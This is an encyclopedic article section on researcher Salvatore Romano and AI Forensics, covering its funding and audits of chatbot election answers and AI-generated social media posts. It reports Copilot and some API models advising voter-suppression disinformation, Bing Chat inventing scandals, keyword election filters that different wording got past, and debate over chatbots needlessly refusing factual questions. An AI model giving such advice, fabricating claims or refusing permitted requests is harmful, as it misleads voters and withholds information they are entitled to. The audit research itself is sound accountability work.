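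Tracking Exposed had wanted to govern itself without a hierarchy, but AI Forensics has a director, Faddoul, and heads of research, operations, policy and fundraising. Romano heads research, while Agosti has moved into an advisory role as "Strategy & Advisor". Much of the staff carried over, including Natalie Kerby, Alvaro de Frutos and Katya Viadziorchyk, who appear both in Agosti's list of contributors and on AI Forensics' current team page. The team nearly doubled in 2023 and had 17 members by early 2025, according to *Report March 2025* (2025), which AI Forensics submitted under the EU's code of practice on disinformation.

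The budget grew by 50 per cent in 2023. Grants and other philanthropic funding supplied 82 per cent of the money, and contracts supplied 18 per cent. The budget grew despite what Faddoul calls a "sudden model shift" at the group's largest funder, which he does not name. The shift put a "critical strain" on the group's plans, but the Open Society Foundation, Luminate and the Limelight Foundation filled the gap.

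In 2024 the budget grew by nearly 50 per cent again, according to AI Forensics' *Annual Report 2024*. Two years of such growth would more than double the 2022 budget, although neither report gives totals. The Omidyar Network became a funder, and Civitates promised two years of core funding from 2025. AI Forensics also won a share of two European Commission contracts for work on the DSA. In one, led by the consultancy Visionary Analytics, it helps to gather evidence and monitor whether platforms comply. The other, led by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, covers risks such as threats to elections, gender-based violence and harm to minors.

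These contracts make AI Forensics less dependent on foundations, but the Commission now pays an organisation that also brings it evidence against platforms. AI Forensics describes itself as fully independent of the platforms, and the contracts don't contradict that. It may find it harder to stay independent of the regulator's priorities. Faddoul told Ströbele Romero that political consensus influences which problems get attention, with intimate images shared without consent near the top and climate disinformation near the bottom. Paid enforcement work could steer the group's research towards the problems that already get the most attention. Faddoul also said that regulators do not always pay for the work they request, and that much EU research money goes to three-year projects with ten or more partners, which makes it hard to respond when priorities change.

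### Romano's titles and doctorate

Romano's website calls him a co-founder of AI Forensics, but the organisation's own account has changed. An earlier version of its *About Us* page named only Agosti and Faddoul as founders, as did its head of funding in the NGI interview. The newer version, which includes the 2025 annual report, names Agosti, Faddoul and Romano as the founders in 2021. Faddoul and Romano also take part in AlgoFeed, an Italian university project whose *Team* page calls Faddoul "co-founder and director" but Romano only "Head of Research".

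AI Forensics has not explained the change on the page. The new wording shows that it now accepts Romano's description, but adds no evidence about what happened in 2021. He was already active in January 2021, when he helped lead the winter-school project. The title is reasonable if a founder is someone who helped build the team from its first year. Only a registration record could show whether he was also a founder in the legal sense.

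His main title is better documented, since both Agosti and MozFest called him head of research in 2023. But in December of that year, Helming quoted him as "Senior Researcher" in *Microsoft's Bing Chat*, a press release from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch about a joint chatbot study. She gave his colleague Riccardo Angius the title "Applied Math Lead and Researcher", so she does not seem to have used a generic label for everyone. AI Forensics may have rearranged its posts as the team grew, or someone may have made a mistake. One press release is weak evidence that Romano had stopped leading research, and AI Forensics has listed him as head of research since.

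He is also working towards a doctorate in the AI and Data for Society group at the Internet Interdisciplinary Institute in Barcelona. The institute belongs to the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, an online university also listed in Mozilla's database entry. Tech Policy Press calls him an industrial PhD candidate, which means he does his research with both a university and an employer, presumably AI Forensics. His profiles describe his research only broadly, as work on platform accountability and algorithm audits, and give no thesis title, supervisor or starting date.

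## Audits of chatbots and AI-generated posts at AI Forensics

In 2023 Romano extended his work from recommendations to chatbots. Microsoft had launched Bing Chat, later renamed Copilot, that February. The chatbot searched the web with Bing, then used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to write an answer from the results, with links to its sources. Voters who used it got a single answer instead of a list of websites.

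### Bing Chat and the elections of October 2023

AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch tested these answers before the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse on 8 October and the Swiss federal election on 22 October. The academic paper on the data is *A Dataset to Assess Microsoft Copilot Answers* (2024), by Romano (first author), Angius and colleagues.

The team first held a workshop at which political scientists, communication researchers and local journalists suggested what voters might ask. It turned their ideas into templates, filled in the names of parties, candidates and topics, and had native speakers translate the results. The resulting 3,515 prompts, in English, German, French and Italian, covered matters such as how to vote, who was standing and what the polls showed. The team later added questions about Hubert Aiwanger, Bavaria's deputy premier, after a scandal broke over an antisemitic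 leaflet he had allegedly distributed at school.

Copilot had no API, so the team used a form of sock-puppet audit. For each prompt, software opened a new browser with no history, connected through a Swiss or German internet address, and set the language and country to match a local voter's. It left the chatbot on its default "Balanced" style. Microsoft's checks for automated visitors often interrupted the work, but the software collected 5,561 answers between 21 August and 2 October. *Generative AI and elections* (2023), the joint report by AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, gives a higher total of 5,759.

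Thirteen people then graded 1,374 of the answers. An answer with any wrong fact counted as a factual error. An answer without errors counted as an evasion if the chatbot refused, changed the subject or added a disclaimer. The rest counted as "absolutely accurate". Graders consulted a colleague only when they could not decide, so the study does not measure how often two graders would have agreed.

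They found factual errors in 420 answers, or 30.6 per cent. Another 538 were evasive and 416 were accurate. The press release rounded the error rate to "nearly 30%", while AI Forensics' project page, *Prompting Elections*, gives it as one third. Both figures understate the error rate among the 836 answers that were not evasive, half of which contained an error.

Bing Chat was also inconsistent. The team asked it thirteen times in German who was standing in Hesse. On 21 August it named two outdated candidates, including Volker Bouffier, a former state premier who had retired from politics more than a year earlier. Three days later it named the right people, and a week after that it repeated the mistake. Every browser started blank, unlike in the YouTube test with volunteers, so users' histories cannot explain the variation.

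Some errors were more damaging than an outdated name. Bing Chat falsely claimed that a Swiss member of parliament had taken money to promote legal cannabis from a lobby group financed by drug companies. It also attributed wrong polling figures to news outlets that had reported the right ones, so the links made the false answers look credible.

Just over half of the English answers were accurate, compared with 28 per cent of the German and 19 per cent of the French. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics conclude that the chatbot worked worse in languages other than English. However, the mix of questions that the coders graded differed between languages. Romano and colleagues explain that the coders prioritised German and French answers over English ones for general questions that the software repeated often. If those questions were harder than average, the different mix accounts for part of the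 gap. Repetition also affects the overall error rate, because the 1,374 answers came from 597 prompts.

The study also does not compare the chatbot with other sources a voter might have used, such as ordinary search results. The grading was strict, and people make mistakes too. The academic paper's introduction, for example, swaps the dates of the German and Swiss elections, which would have counted as a factual error in a chatbot's answer. Microsoft and its competitors have since replaced their models several times, so the 30.6 per cent figure applies only to a 2023 product.

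### Microsoft's reply and the follow-up test

AlgorithmWatch published interim findings in October 2023 as *ChatGPT and Co* and sent Microsoft's German office six prompts that had produced bad answers. Microsoft replied that it had made significant improvements, that Bing Chat now drew on the top search results, and that it had corrected some of the answers. It also recommended the stricter "Precise" setting for sensitive topics, but kept "Balanced" as the default.

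In November a researcher repeated the six prompts by hand and tried 14 others that Microsoft had not seen. Bing Chat now gave correct polling figures for Bavaria and described the Aiwanger affair accurately. It also declined to recommend Telegram channels for news about the Swiss election, although it had earlier recommended four, three of them extremist or leaning extremist. But it still matched Swiss candidates with the wrong cantons, and in two out of three attempts it invented a corruption story about a politician.

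AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics summarise this as little change, which understates the corrections. The test was large enough to show that Bing Chat still invented scandals, but too small to show whether its overall error rate had fallen. Bing Chat responded to all three German prompts about Telegram with the same English refusal, so Microsoft had probably made that correction by blocking the topic instead of improving the answers.

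### Counting refusals

In spring 2024, AI Forensics and *Nieuwsuur*, a Dutch public television programme, asked Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to plan campaigns for the European Parliament election. Asked for a strategy to discourage Dutch people from voting, Copilot recommended spreading "deliberately incorrect information" through anonymous channels. After *Nieuwsuur* contacted the companies, Google and Microsoft used refusals much more widely, making their chatbots decline questions about elections.

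In *Chatbots* (2024), Romano, Stanusch and colleagues measured how consistently chatbots moderate, meaning that they refuse or deflect certain questions. The team focused on filters that sit on top of the language model, check the conversation and replace risky answers with a stock message. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), a book chapter that Romano co-wrote, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues call this "active moderation" and contrast it with "passive moderation", in which a company retrains the model itself.

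Active moderation is easy to count because it is visible in the page's code. Copilot displayed ordinary answers in a text block and blocked ones in an element labelled "meta-disclaimer", which always contained the same sentence. The researchers therefore did not need people to judge whether an answer was evasive, although they had needed them in the Bing Chat study.

The researchers wrote 50 questions about the EU election and 50 about the coming US presidential election, translated them all into nine other languages, and used software to ask Copilot each question twice in every language in July 2024. Copilot blocked 90 of the 100 EU election queries in English, but only 28 of the 100 in German, the most common native language in the EU. It blocked 80 per cent in Polish, 74 in Italian, 72 in French, 58 in Spanish, and between 20 and 30 in Dutch, Greek, Romanian and Swedish. Polish had a higher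 rate than German and Spanish, so neglect of smaller languages can't fully explain the differences.

In a separate test, the team changed only the words that identified the election. Copilot blocked 81 per cent of prompts that used "European parliamentary" or its translations, but 62 per cent of those that used "Euro". The filter evidently responded to particular words, so a user could get past it by accident.

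Gemini's website was much stricter and refused 98 of 100 questions the team typed in by hand. ChatGPT's website had no comparable filter and answered most of the questions, but it wrongly stated that voting in European elections was not compulsory in any member state.

The researchers also sent ten English prompts about campaign strategy to three Gemini models and eight OpenAI models through the companies' APIs. No election filter blocked any of the prompts, though Gemini's website had refused all ten in April. Five of the models gave direct advice on how to keep Dutch voters at home, and one Gemini model suggested false claims about registration deadlines. Someone producing propaganda in bulk would be more likely to use the API than the website. The difference also supports Romano's early warning that an API may not show what users see.

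### Whether refusing is better

A high moderation rate is not always good for voters, because it counts needless refusals as well as sensible ones. The 100 questions imitated those of ordinary citizens, and some had simple factual answers. A chatbot that refuses to say whether voting is compulsory avoids a mistake but withholds useful information. In the Bing Chat study, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics had complained that evasions made the tool less useful.

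Stanusch and colleagues still prefer that chatbots strictly refuse election-related prompts until companies have other effective safeguards. This was reasonable when about half of a chatbot's direct answers contained errors, and a refusal at least sent Copilot's users to ordinary search results. The argument weakens as chatbots become more accurate, because each refusal prevents fewer mistakes. It remains stronger for requests to design a disinformation campaign, because an accurate and capable model could do more harm.

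About three months after the first measurements, the researchers repeated the 50 EU questions by hand in four languages. Copilot's moderation rate had fallen from 90 to 30 per cent in English and from 80 to 28 per cent in Polish. The rate was now roughly 30 per cent in all four languages, so moderation was more even, mainly because Copilot blocked far less. The European election was over by then, so Microsoft may have relaxed the filter deliberately, but the researchers discovered the change only by chance.

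In 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* compared chatbots' responses to harmful requests and found that protection still varied. Meta AI's consumer version blocked most of the requests before the model responded, while Gemini's consumer version added essentially no protection. The audit covered subjects such as self-harm but not elections, so it does not show what happened to Google's election filter.

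### The Digital Services Act and chatbots

Romano and his co-authors present these audits as evidence for enforcing the DSA. The DSA requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which under Article 34 include harm to elections. The European Commission designated Bing as one of these search engines in April 2023, and Stanusch and colleagues argue that the duties cover Copilot because Microsoft built it into Bing.

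A wrong answer about a candidate does not in itself break the law. The Commission would have to show that Microsoft had failed to assess the risk properly or do enough about it, and the DSA does not clearly define systemic risk. Repeated tests are more useful than a single screenshot because they can show that errors are regular.

According to Helming, the Commission called the Bing Chat findings highly relevant to the DSA. In March 2024 it asked Bing, Google Search and six social media platforms how they were handling the risks that generative AI posed to elections. In May it demanded internal documents about Copilot that Microsoft had left out of its first reply. The Commission had its own reasons to examine generative AI in an election year, so the audit may not have prompted these requests.

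The law fits other chatbots less well. Google offers Gemini at its own web address, so it is harder to treat as part of Google Search. The DSA also defines content moderation as action against material that users provide, whereas a chatbot generates the text itself. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates general-purpose models but not content moderation. When a company builds such a model into a very large platform or search engine, the AI Act generally presumes that complying with the DSA's risk rules is enough. Stanusch and colleagues therefore doubt that the AI Act will suffice, and want independent researchers to have access to the companies' data.

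### AI-generated posts on TikTok and Instagram

In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), Stanusch, Degeling, Romano and three colleagues examined posts that people and automated accounts had made with generative AI. They wanted to know how often such posts appeared when users had not asked for them, and whether the platforms labelled them.

They chose 13 hashtags, including translations, on subjects such as Donald Trump, Volodymyr Zelensky, the pope, health and history. In June 2025 they searched for these from new accounts with IP addresses in Spain, Germany and Poland, and examined the top 30 results of each search. They used search results because TikTok's main feed depends heavily on what a user has already watched.

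No software could reliably detect the different kinds of AI imagery, so two people coded each post independently. They saw only the image or video, because its hashtags or AI label might have influenced them. They disagreed on about 10 per cent of a first sample. After discussing that sample, they disagreed on about 4 per cent of the remaining posts and settled those cases together.

On TikTok they found AI imagery in 183 of 720 results on 16 June and 161 of 690 on 26 June, or roughly a quarter each time. It was much rarer on Instagram, where the study's text gives 4.9 per cent but the counts in its table, 19 of 690, come to less than 3 per cent. About half of the AI posts on TikTok were labelled or disclosed as AI by their creator. On Instagram the share was 23 per cent, or three of just 13 posts. Instagram's website did not show the labels.

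The team also analysed 153 accounts that seemed to produce AI posts in bulk and called them "Agentic AI Accounts". These accounts had posted more than 80 per cent of the AI content in TikTok's search results. The researchers classified them by what they posted and how often. They could not see how much of the work a person did, so they could not confirm that software ran the accounts with little human help, as the name implies.

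The coders rarely disagreed, which shows that they applied the same rules, but a convincing fake could still fool both of them. They left 3.65 per cent of the TikTok results undecided, including six videos about Zelensky. The true share of AI imagery may therefore be higher, and hand coding is most likely to miss the most deceptive posts.

The choice of hashtags, by contrast, could have raised the figure. The team picked some subjects partly because AI images of them had already gone viral, such as the picture of the pope in a designer coat. Searches for recipes or football might have turned up much less AI-generated content. Many posts also appeared in more than one search, and the team counted them each time. The study's summary states that one TikTok video in four shows AI-generated content, but the evidence supports this only for the top results of these searches in June 2025.

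A missing label is not always a breach of the rules, either. The DSA lists prominent markings as a measure against generated images that could pass for real people or events. Many of the posts about Trump and Zelensky were obvious satire, such as depictions of politicians as toddlers. Meta, which owns Instagram, did not require users to label still images made with AI. The authors draw no legal conclusions, but they call for stronger enforcement of labelling.

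Romano also co-wrote a follow-up about TikTok with four others late in 2025. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) monitored 354 of the bulk-posting accounts from 13 August to 13 September. They collected 43,798 posts and put the accounts' combined views at more than 4.5 billion. One account posted 70 times in a day. Almost a third of the accounts sexualised women's bodies, in some cases with childlike features, and others posted racist material or invented news.

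The accounts left 55 per cent of their AI posts unlabelled, and TikTok had added its own general label to only 1.38 per cent. The team found the accounts through TikTok's For You feed, which favours posts that are already attracting attention, so the view counts show how far successful accounts can reach rather than how a typical one performs. The 55 per cent applies only to these accounts, not to all AI content on TikTok. Few of their posts earned money directly from the platform. Although 129 accounts had enough followers for TikTok's payment scheme, only 13 per cent of those accounts' posts qualified.

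### Romano's public views

On his website, Romano calls auditing algorithms "a democratic imperative" and more than a technical exercise. He wants technology to serve people and societies, not only corporate interests, and sees audits as a way to make hidden systems transparent. For example, when outsiders repeated their test of Copilot, they found that Microsoft had sharply reduced a safeguard for voters, which the public would probably not have known otherwise.

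In December 2023 he made a more disputable claim about the Bing Chat results, telling Helming that malicious actors were not the only source of misinformation and that "general-purpose chatbots can be just as threatening to the information ecosystem". He added that flagging other people's AI content was not enough for Microsoft to meet its responsibilities, because its own tools produced false information at scale.

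Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that people have overestimated the influence of generative AI on election outcomes. They reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects some had predicted did not occur and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. This is consistent with the error rates, because a chatbot can give many wrong answers without changing who wins. Someone who gets the wrong election date may still lose their vote.

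Romano's comparison of chatbots to deliberate propaganda campaigns is harder to defend because the Bing Chat study measured what the chatbot wrote, not how many voters asked it about the elections or believed its answers. Microsoft reported more than 1.9 billion Copilot chats in 2023, but the researchers did not know how many concerned politics. A propagandist also repeats a chosen story to many people, whereas Bing Chat never invented the same scandal twice when given the same prompt again. Its errors could mislead individuals and damage a candidate's reputation, but they were less likely to push many voters in one direction. To show that chatbots were as great a threat as deliberate campaigns, researchers would need to compare how many people each reached and what those people came to believe.
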